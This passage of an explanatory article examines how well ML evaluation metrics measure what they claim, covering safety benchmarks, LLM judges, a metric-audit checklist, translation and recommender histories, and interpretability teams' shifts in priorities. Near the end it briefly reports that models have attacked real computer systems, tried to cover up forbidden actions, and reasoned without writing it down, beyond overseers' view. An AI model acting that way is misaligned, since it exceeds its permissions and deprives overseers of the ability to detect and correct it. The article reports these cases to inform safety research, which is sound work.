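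BenchMIRT supports Ren and colleagues' conclusions about particular benchmarks and their finding that resistance to jailbreaks is largely separate from capability. It also qualifies the suspicion that safety scores mostly reflect capability, since most of the safety benchmarks it describes had a dimension of their own. However, the two studies covered different benchmarks, and Ai2 counted GPQA as a test of reasoning from the start. Ai2 also says that its findings do not necessarily mean that the benchmarks are flawed. A high a₂, like a correlation, shows that a question's results are associated with reasoning but does not explain why.

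### A bias benchmark that tests reading

BBQ is the clearest case in these audits because its design suggests how the confounding could work. Its multiple-choice questions describe two people from different social groups. In Ai2's example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber. If the question asks who had trouble with the phone and the text does not say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the grandfather seems to rely on a stereotype about age. In the disambiguated version, the text gives the answer.

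*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models by computing the correlation between each pair of benchmarks' rankings of the models. Ignoring signs, accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, had a higher average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, so it ranked models more like a reasoning test than like another bias test. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

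林 (2026), in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, a news report on Stanford research, describes a possible confound in the bias benchmark BBQ. A biased model that spots trick questions can choose "unknown" and appear unbiased, while an unbiased model that misses the trick appears biased. BBQ would then be closer to a test of reading comprehension than of bias.

This explanation concerns the ambiguous questions but does not fit easily with the earlier results. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the disambiguated ones. If BBQ accuracy combines both kinds, its link to reasoning could come mainly from the disambiguated questions, which BBQ's creators intended as a question-answering control. Newer models may also behave differently from those of 2024. Reporting results for the two kinds separately on current models would help settle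 this.

The comparison with other bias benchmarks also sets a low standard, because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same safety concept often agree only weakly. This may be because "bias" covers several different things, so BBQ might disagree with the others and still measure one kind of bias well. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept, and BBQ shares its multiple-choice format with many reasoning tests. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, so BBQ may follow general capability more than reasoning in particular. Three separate analyses link BBQ scores to capability, but none included a test of whether making a model more biased would change its score.

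### The choice of scorer

Besides capability, the scoring method can confound safety benchmark results. Many safety benchmarks use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and paired each set of prompts with all five scorers. A scorer here is the judge model together with its instructions and scale. They tested 13 open models and gave the same saved answers to every scorer, so any difference between scorers on one set of prompts came from the scoring.

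The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer rated 97% of answers to the benchmark's own prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe. Across all combinations of prompts and scorers, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099). This held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

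A harsh scorer would not change the ranking if it raised every model's rate equally. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks in most combinations of prompts and scorer, even after the researchers excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which hardly distinguished between models. But one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks. Agreement between benchmarks also varied with the type of harm. They ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but in six of ten categories, two benchmarks' rankings for the same harm agreed no better than one benchmark's rankings for different harms.

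## How to audit a metric before adopting it

Most of the checks that revealed problems with the metrics in earlier sections were simple, but researchers usually ran them only after a field had relied on the metric for years. Anyone choosing a metric can run them before adopting it. The table lists ten steps in rough order of cost, starting with the cheapest. An auditor can stop at the first serious failure, because a metric on which a random system scores well is rarely worth testing further with paid human ratings.

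| Step | What it needs | Failure it catches | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the target, and what should and should not move the score | Thought | A score that mixes several properties | Brier scores that mostly tracked accuracy |
| 2. Read the scoring code | Hours of reading | Rules that give credit away | Point adjustment; τ-bench's impossible tasks |
| 3. Score no-skill and blind baselines | A few cheap runs | Credit without the ability or the required input | Average cell response; dates in membership tests |
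| 4. Randomise what should matter | Cheap runs, sometimes retraining | Scores that do not depend on learning | Guided backpropagation; sparse autoencoder scores |
| 5. Degrade outputs by known amounts | Edited outputs | Real differences that the score misses or reverses | FID on corrupted Muse images |
| 6. Make edits that should change nothing | Edited outputs and people to check them | Penalties for harmless differences | BLEU on a good paraphrase |
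| 7. Test rival explanations | Extra measurements | Confounding variables | Model capability in safety benchmarks |
| 8. Compare with a trusted standard among closely matched systems | Human ratings or experiments | Range restriction and outliers | BLEU among the best translation systems |
| 9. Repeat across seeds | Repeated runs | Luck | Best of 41 random anomaly detectors |
| 10. Optimise the metric and inspect the result | Training, then inspection | Ways to raise the score without improving quality | Image generators trained to lower FID |

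### Stating the target and reading the code

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, to show how to define the skills a test is meant to measure. Its designers said the problems require reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each contributes to the difficulty. The problems also require arithmetic, which is not one of the target skills. The designers gave their own model a calculator, but other teams may not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7, which the scoring program evaluates, so that models don't lose marks for arithmetic errors.

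An auditor can make two separate lists, one of changes that should lower the score and one of changes that should not. For GSM8K, the first list would include adding a flaw to the chain of reasoning, and the second would include renaming the people in a problem. Steps 5 and 6 use these edits, and writing the lists in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

Reading the scoring code would have revealed the unearned credit in point adjustment and in τ-bench's impossible tasks. The auditor should also read the code that assembles the reference answers, because annotators often disagree and the code needs a rule for choosing between their answers.

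### Baselines and randomisation

Baselines are easier to interpret alongside a ceiling. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models fill in psychological questionnaires as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. They scored how well the answers reproduced patterns in the real employees' answers, such as the correlations between questions. The best language model scored 0.81, a purely statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers, which serve as the ceiling, scored 0.89. The statistical model had some advantage because it had seen real answers to the same questions, but its result shows that a model can score 0.81 without understanding the person or the questions.

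One study shuffled the questions to see what score one of its measures gives by chance. The measure compares how questions cluster together in two sets of answers. On one questionnaire, 10 of the 37 language models scored within the range that shuffling produced.

A network with random weights can score well above chance, so the auditor should check how much training adds to the score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses random-weight models as a baseline when comparing language models with recordings of brain activity. The baseline scores show how much of the match comes from the network's design and from the statistical fit to the recordings.

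Effect sizes put the gap between genuine and random outputs on the same scale as the gap between competing systems. One such measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen score from the set with the higher average beats one from the other set 92% of the time when d is 2, but only 53% of the time when d is 0.1.

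*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored five language models' answers to 11,528 Reddit questions by their similarity to people's replies. As a random baseline, it paired each question with a model's answer to a different question. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts, separated genuine from mismatched answers with a d of about 2, but separated no two models by as much as 0.1. BERTScore precision, which matches individual words by their meaning in context, had a d of about 0.8 between genuine and mismatched answers and up to 0.63 between models. But the models' average answer lengths ranged from 12 to 33 words, and adjusting for length reduced the 0.63 to 0.09.

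Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that no metric they tested does both jobs well. They attribute this to the metrics because all of them scored the same answers. But the five models may have been about equally good, in which case a correct metric would give them equal scores. Three language model judges also separated the models only weakly. An auditor needs pairs with a known difference to tell these explanations apart.

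### Edits that should and should not move the score

Psychologists worked out the logic of such tests for measures of personality and ability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed that researchers usually validated a measure by showing that it agreed with other measures of the same trait (convergent validation). They also asked for evidence that it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validation).

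A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of these methods. Suppose parents and teachers both rate children's shyness and aggression. The parents' shyness ratings should correlate more with the teachers' shyness ratings than with the parents' own aggression ratings. If they don't, the ratings depend more on who gave them than on the trait. A similar effect may explain why Desai and colleagues sometimes found that AI benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept.

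Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, turned the two requirements into experiments. Their program builds a metric for a new task by combining existing metrics and language model judges to match a small set of human ratings. They then edit the outputs and compute

sensitivity = share of outputs that score lower after an edit that makes them worse

stability = 1 − average change in score after an edit that preserves quality

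with scores on a common scale and changes counted without their sign. A metric that gives every output the same score has a perfect stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A metric that scores at random has a sensitivity of about 0.5. The auditor therefore needs both numbers.

Ryan and colleagues' metrics detected between 81.0% and 97.8% of the damaged outputs, depending on the dataset. On the same three datasets, the metrics' rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.32 to 0.37 with one of the two language models the researchers tried. Ignoring ties, this means the metrics ordered about two thirds of pairs the same way people did. Deliberate damage is probably easier to spot than the differences between real outputs, so high sensitivity is weak evidence that a metric can compare similar outputs correctly.

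Sensitivity also doesn't show whether a metric reflects the size of the damage. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested nine metrics for computer-written radiology reports at five levels of severity, from harmless rewording to dangerous contradictions. Scores should fall with each increase in severity, but on all nine metrics they rose at two of the four steps. For example, reports with one dangerous error scored higher than reports with only trivial inaccuracies.

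Li and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to their own test, because the trivial inaccuracies changed more of the text than the dangerous error did. Each level also had only four pairs of reports. Still, the reversal suggests that the metrics respond to the amount of text changed, which matters when reports of a 3 cm and an 8 cm mass differ by a single digit. An auditor would have to compare edits of the same length to learn whether the metrics also respond to how dangerous an error is.

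Some edits provably change nothing, so nobody has to check them. Take a two-layer network

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

where W₁ and W₂ are its weights. Multiplying W₁ by 10 and dividing W₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z). Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, use this to rule out several metrics that judge how well a network was trained from its weights alone. Rescaling can make those metrics as large or as small as one likes.

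One such metric, α, does not change when the weights are rescaled. It describes the shape of the distribution of a weight matrix's eigenvalues, and its proponents say that well-trained layers have values between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then replaced one layer at a time. Resetting certain layers to their untrained values hardly affected accuracy but often moved α far outside that range. Randomising a layer sometimes left α at 5, within the range, even though it ruined the network's accuracy. A defender of α could explain the first result by saying that the reset layers really were untrained, but that would not explain the second. Other researchers had already used such metrics to set learning rates and to decide which parts of a network to remove.

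### Testing language model judges

Researchers had mostly tested language model judges by checking whether irrelevant changes, such as a longer answer, alter the verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also tested whether relevant changes do. Their validity profile has two numbers:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

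Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. A meaningful edit might change "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins, or delete the "may". Three people confirmed which edits made a claim overreach. A judge that changes its verdict readily gets a higher R but a lower S, so the researchers collected graded scores and set each judge's threshold to keep S at or above 0.90.

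On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges correctly ignored almost all the harmless edits but missed about two thirds of the meaningful ones. The best judge missed 44%. The judges detected 45% of edits that strengthened a quantifier to extend a claim to more cases, but only 21% of edits that removed a hedge. R may understate what the judges detected, because a judge can register a change without moving its score past the threshold. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

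Chen and colleagues also ran a blind baseline on the datasets that researchers use to validate judges. Each item pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. A predictor that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs on four public datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore agree with these labels fairly often without assessing what the answers say.

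### Rival explanations

One of those datasets, RewardBench, shows that trying to remove a confounder can reverse it. Its designers tried to keep the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one, so that a judge could not score well by favouring long answers. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. The surface predictor did worst on RM-Bench, which presents every pair in three styles, with an accuracy of 54.7%.

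Controlled changes can also show whether a metric distinguishes between two causes of a low score. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests RAGAS faithfulness, a score for systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. On 500 questions, swapping the top document for a worse one lowered the score by 19.3 percentage points, and swapping the writing model for a weaker one lowered it by 15.9. The paper counts this as a failure of discriminant validity, because a developer could not tell from a low score which part to repair. However, a worse document may cause the model to write a less faithful answer, in which case the score should fall.

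Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "abilities" researchers extract from many benchmark results using statistical models are often proxies for model size. A statistical model that estimated the effect of size separately predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than one based on scaling laws.

### How many close comparisons an audit needs

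The first section gave an example of a metric that picks the better of two systems 75% of the time across a whole field but only 56% of the time among the leaders. To find out which figure applies to close comparisons, an auditor needs pairs of similar systems whose true order is known. The standard approximation for the number of independent pairs is

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

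where p₀ is the accuracy to rule out and p₁ is the true accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Accuracy to rule out | True accuracy | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 75% | about 50 |
| 50% (guessing) | 75% | about 30 |
| 50% (guessing) | 56% | about 540 |

Few fields have enough systems to form 50 separate pairs, because pairs that share no system require 100 systems. Translation researchers typically had 10 to 15 systems per language pair, and Stein and colleagues had 8 to 13 image generators per dataset. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, but at most six of those can be separate. Pairs that share a system still add some information, but if a metric overrates one system's style, the same error affects all 11 pairs that include it. With six separate pairs, a metric could rank every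 pair correctly and still have a true accuracy as low as 54%, by a 95% confidence interval.

Close pairs are also the most expensive to judge, because the number of ratings needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. A gap one fifth as large takes 25 times as many ratings. Microsoft's 541 pairs with modest differences were an exception because the company had already paid for ratings of thousands of systems.

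Adding test questions does not make up for having too few systems. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) compares search metrics on all 66 pairs in its dataset, using up to 5,000 queries, and measures how many queries each metric needs to detect a difference. It cautions that needing fewer queries does not show that a metric's distinctions match what users prefer.

Having too few systems to test makes it hard to choose between metrics. On one set of English–German translations, Gao and colleagues found that a common rank correlation gave 31 metrics only 14 distinct values. Under that correlation, 196 of the 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly, compared with 412 under their own measure, which uses ratings of individual segments.

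### When the trusted standard is noisy or wrong

Human ratings sometimes put the worse system first. If people identify the better system with probability h, the metric does so with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

measured agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If human judgments are right 80% of the time (h = 0.8), a metric that is right 75% of the time agrees with them on 65% of pairs, and one that is right 56% of the time agrees on 54%. Telling the two metrics apart takes about 146 pairs, roughly three times as many as if the human judgments were always right.

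Expert judgement can be noisy, even in radiology, where developers have validated several metrics against six radiologists' counts of the errors in computer-written reports. Li and colleagues found that, for clinically significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and how the reports had been selected. Averaging over raters makes the counts much more reliable. If two raters typically correlate at 0.4, the average of six has a reliability of 0.80, but at 0.12 it has only 0.45.

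The agreement statistic also has to suit how raters are assigned. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that Cohen's κ, a common choice, assumes the same two raters score every item, while most evaluations of AI agents rotate their judges or annotators. Krippendorff's α, which Tomsett and colleagues used for saliency metrics, allows the raters to change.

A reference can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examines a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in texts in six languages. Two annotators had marked nearly every text independently. When they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept Annotator A's version 98.7% of the time. The benchmark's documentation did not mention this default.

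The researchers scored each annotator's marks as if they were a system's output, using two references: the one supplied with the benchmark and a new set of expert marks. Annotator A's F1 was 4.95 points higher on the supplied reference than on the expert one, and Annotator B's was 2.00 points higher. In Hindi, A led B by 3.97 points on the supplied reference but trailed by 1.30 on the expert one, although the second gap could be due to chance. Marks in the supplied reference were often copied from A, so these differences may be larger than they would be for a model whose output wasn't used to make the reference. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers keep all the annotators' labels so that anyone can measure how much the choice of reference changes a score.

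Some targets, such as the features that a language model has learned, have no trusted standard, so researchers use artificial data or planted shortcuts instead. For algorithms that predict outcomes, Coston offers another approach, which tests whether an algorithm predicts acceptable stand-ins for the target better than it predicts something it should not. In an example on university admissions, the algorithm passed when that something was gender but not when it was race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the test may miss a real difference.

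### Repeating the measurement and optimising the score

Random seeds affect both how a system trains and the answers it gives. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) cites an experiment with three training algorithms and various seeds, in which neural networks' performance ranged from 77% to 83%. If a metric's ranking of two methods changes with the seed, one run of each is not enough to choose between them.

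*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers. Sampling many answers per question removes the second kind, but it can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance. Enough samples will make this difference significant, even though both models would get every question right by majority vote over many answers. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter.

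The last step is to optimise the metric and judge the result by other means. Ryan and colleagues built metrics from 25 of τ-bench's airline tasks, used them to improve a customer-service agent, and tested the agent on 25 others. Its success rate on the test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they optimised the benchmark's own pass-or-fail result. This is encouraging, but the uncertainty was 6 percentage points for the 72% figure and 11 for the 68% figure. The benchmark also rewards inaction on impossible tasks, so it would help to check whether the agent improved on the possible ones.

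### False alarms

A metric that passes all ten steps may still have a fault that none of them tests for, just as parametric noise injection passed the checklist for adversarial defences. A metric may also fail a step only because the test is faulty.

A human check kept Chen and colleagues from counting some of their judges' correct reactions as errors. Some edits they intended to be harmless padded a sentence with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67% of a first batch of 46 such edits, most annotators thought the claim's strength had changed. A simple filter for these phrases cut this to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about edits that only added length, so the researchers dropped both kinds of length edit.

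A wrong estimate of chance can make a metric show an effect that doesn't exist. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of a reinforcement learning method, withdrew one of its own tests for this reason. The researchers had trained a model with two different seeds, and both runs changed the results on many of the same problems. They took this overlap as evidence of a real effect because it was larger than it would be if the changes were spread evenly over all the problems. But chance changes fall mainly on borderline problems, so the same ones tend to change in both runs even if training does nothing.

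Suppose that 20 of 200 problems are borderline, each with an even chance of changing in each run. About ten of them change in each run, and about five change in both runs. The faulty calculation predicts an overlap of only 0.5 problems. An auditor can catch such errors by first running the test on a case where the answer is known, such as two fresh samples from the untrained model.

### How often researchers make these checks

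Researchers have already proposed ways to audit metrics. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adapted psychologists' tests of reliability and validity to text generation and applied them to 16 metrics for summaries. But such checks are far from routine. Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers record what each of 445 papers introducing a language model benchmark had done.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
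|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

These figures probably overstate how much testing took place, because a paper could count as giving evidence of validity by arguing that its tasks were realistic, without running an experiment. Almost half of the definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning researchers dispute. None of the figures covers randomisation or degradation tests.

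The reviewers also had to use some judgement. Two of them independently read each of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was a moderate 0.52. The review covers six leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and those that companies release without peer review. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers publish a completed checklist with each new benchmark and explain every item they skipped.

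## What late discovery costs a field

The table shows when researchers adopted ten of the metrics and tests in earlier sections, when someone exposed their faults, and what changed afterwards.

| Metric or test | In use since | Shown to be weak | What had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2002 | 2006 | Neural metrics do better, but nearly all translation papers up to 2020 reported BLEU |
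| FID | 2017 | 2018 (sample size), 2022 (ImageNet classes) | Still standard, though some papers add a DINOv2 distance |
| Judging saliency maps by eye | Before 2018 | 2018 | Researchers run randomisation tests but have no conclusive score |
| Robust accuracy under a fixed attack | By 2017 | 2018 | By 2020, nearly all defence papers used attacks adapted to the defence |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 2018 | 2021 | Researchers have mostly replaced it |
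| Recommendation metrics on sampled items | Before 2020 | 2020 | Researchers have published corrections |
| Automated interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders | By 2023 | 2025 | Still part of a standard benchmark |
| Membership tests that compare old texts with new ones | By 2023 | 2024 | Several newer test sets have the same fault |
| τ-bench's airline tasks | 2024 | 2025 | The maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 |
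| Correlation of cells' changes from control | Before 2025 | 2025 | Competitions and benchmarks combine several scores |

For the metrics in the table with a known adoption date, the first strong criticism came one to four years later. The true average delay is probably longer, because the table leaves out metrics whose flaws nobody has exposed yet.

The time from criticism to change varied much more. Adversarial robustness researchers changed their practice within about two years, whereas translation researchers were still relying on BLEU 14 years after the first counterexamples. One likely reason is the kind of evidence each field had. A stronger attack produces an image that the defended network gets wrong, so the failure is indisputable. BLEU's critics could show only that it misranks some pairs of systems, so researchers could assume in each new paper that their own comparison was sound.

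A field can also overlook an alternative that already exists. Lyu dates range-based precision and recall to 2018, the same year as point adjustment. In Lyu's audit, the F1 score built on range-based precision and recall was the hardest metric to game on the main archive. Anomaly detection researchers still spent about three years comparing detectors by a score on which random guessing could match the best published methods.

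### Eleven years of translation papers

Machine translation provides the most detailed evidence of what researchers do with a metric after its faults are known. Marie and colleagues searched the main computational linguistics conferences for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title, and examined the 769 from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded which metrics were used, whether people had judged the translations, whether the researchers had tested for statistical significance, and whether the paper included scores copied from earlier papers.

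BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the surveyed translation papers. In 74.3%, the authors reported no other metric and no human evaluation, and that share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better than BLEU. Apart from the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the surveyed conferences. Only two, chrF and RIBES, appeared in more than two papers.

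Other safeguards weakened too. Significance testing was most common in 2011, when 65.0% of papers used it, and it declined sharply after 2016. Before 2015, few papers copied scores from earlier work, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. Copying scores saves researchers the work of rebuilding an earlier system, but it leaves them without that system's translations, which they need for a significance test.

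A BLEU score copied from another paper is comparable only if both papers computed BLEU in the same way. Marie and colleagues took the output of one Chinese-to-English system and changed only how a program split the text into words and standardised its punctuation. BLEU rose from 36.6 to 39.5, a larger gain than the 1 or 2 points that most papers reported.

Differences in training data can have an even larger effect. Researchers often discard long sentences to speed up training, and many don't mention it. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum sentence length from 120 to 60 tokens, an English-to-German system's BLEU fell from 30.9 to 26.6. When a paper compares a new method with a score copied from earlier work, the difference in scores may therefore come from filtering.

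In 2019 and 2020, 38 of the 218 papers (17.4%) had all of these weaknesses. They relied on BLEU alone, did not test for significance, copied at least some of the scores, did not use the standard implementation, and compared systems that had used different data.

Even researchers who tested for significance could pick the wrong system if they reported only BLEU. In a 2020 competition on Japanese-to-English translation, one system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant difference. The second system was ahead on chrF, though not significantly, and human judges ranked it first.

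In their survey, Marie and colleagues counted practices, not false conclusions, and they accept that many of the conclusions may be right. Mathur and colleagues found a high rate of false alarms for BLEU leads of less than 3 points, which gives a rough idea of the error rate. If published comparisons resemble the pairs of systems in that study, many of the gains reported in the surveyed decade were too small for readers to notice. But those pairs came from competing teams, whereas most papers compare a system with a modified version of itself.

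Marie and colleagues also found that the baseline systems in recent papers tended to be stronger than those of ten years before, which makes a false gain less likely. But papers regularly supported general claims with the same few language pairs, nearly all of which included English. Better metrics would not show whether the papers' methods work for other languages.

### Neural recommenders that lost to simple methods

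Work can also go in the wrong direction when the metric is adequate but the comparison is poor. Between 2015 and 2018, neural networks came to dominate research on recommender systems, and each new one supposedly improved on the best earlier methods. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) compared 12 of these methods with a consistent set of older, simpler ones, such as recommending what similar users chose. All 12 came from prestigious conferences and had results that the researchers could reproduce.

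Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural recommendation methods. None of the computationally complex networks was consistently better than existing techniques such as matrix factorisation or linear models. They concluded that the field had reached "a certain level of stagnation" despite its many papers.

Twelve methods are a small sample. If they were a random draw from all such methods, 11 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share as low as about 62%. The researchers could test only the methods they could reproduce, so the sample wasn't random. Methods that nobody can reproduce are unlikely to be better on average, but the researchers couldn't test this.

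The study provides unusually direct evidence of wasted effort, because the simple methods already existed when the neural ones were published, and anyone could have run them. However, it doesn't isolate the harm done by a bad metric. Many recommendation papers of those years also ranked each item against a small random sample, which can reverse the order of systems. Weak baselines and a misleading metric may therefore both have contributed to the apparent progress.

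### Two laboratories change their priorities

Interpretability research, the effort to explain what happens inside a neural network, has two recent cases in which a laboratory publicly explained a change of direction. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would, for the moment, give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks meant to list the concepts a language model represents.

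The team had invested heavily in SAEs but, without a list of the true concepts, found it hard to tell how well they worked. It therefore chose a task that people care about for its own sake, detecting when a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. The researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some test prompts contained kinds of jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safety training) that were not in the training set. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence in capital letters.

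Researchers compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of all the model's activations. They expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts, but thought a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents might do better on unfamiliar ones because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
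|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training set | Much worse than the probe |

Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations was also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE discards relevant information. The SAEs did help the team spot flaws in its dataset, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

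Smith and colleagues write that this experiment alone would not have made them change direction. They also cite other groups' negative results on probing models, making them forget information and steering their behaviour. The few clear successes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had mostly come from narrow or contrived tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of the parallel studies in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They found that simple baselines could match SAEs even at detecting accidental patterns and poor data, where SAEs had first looked promising. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour.

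The announcement does not attribute the change to misleading scores. Among its other results, it does criticise the usual practice of averaging interpretability scores over randomly chosen latents, because the average hardly changes when a few very frequently active latents are uninterpretable. It also advises researchers to put much less effort into improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

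Some commenters on the announcement questioned whether the harmful-intent test was fair. Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. If so, the result casts doubt on using interpretability for this task, not on SAEs in particular. Another commenter pointed out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so the ordinary probe had an advantage. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs, whether the model lacked a clear concept of harmful intent or the SAE had failed to find it.

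In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

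Lindsey's reasons mainly concern the needs of safety work. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such problems, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

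These two decisions show that laboratories can redirect a research programme within about a year. Neither team gave a misleading score as its reason, so the decisions are not evidence of how much harm such a score does. Estimating that harm requires a model.

### A simple cost model

Suppose that a laboratory tries ten ideas and builds on the one with the highest score. Measure scores and true quality in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. An idea with a score of s has an expected quality of r × s, so

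expected gain in true quality = r × 1.54

compared with choosing an idea at random.

| Correlation r | Winner's average lead in score | Winner's average lead in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.71 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 |

The winner's lead in score is the same whatever r is, so readers cannot tell from the published scores whether a laboratory's metric is useless or perfect. With an r of 0.2, the first section's example for the best few systems in a field, only a fifth of the apparent lead is real.

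Testing more ideas is an inefficient way to compensate for a weak metric. The best of 100 scores is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so if the metric's correlation with true quality (r) is 0.2, picking the top-scoring idea improves true quality by about 0.50 standard deviations. A laboratory with a perfect metric gains more, about 0.56, by testing only two ideas.

An audit is worth paying for if the expected improvement in later choices exceeds its cost:

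q × n × (r₁ − r₀) × 1.54 × v > A

where q is the chance that the audit finds a fault and leads to a better metric, n is the number of later rounds of selection, r₀ and r₁ are the correlations with the old and new metrics, v is the value of one standard deviation of true quality, and A is the cost of the audit.

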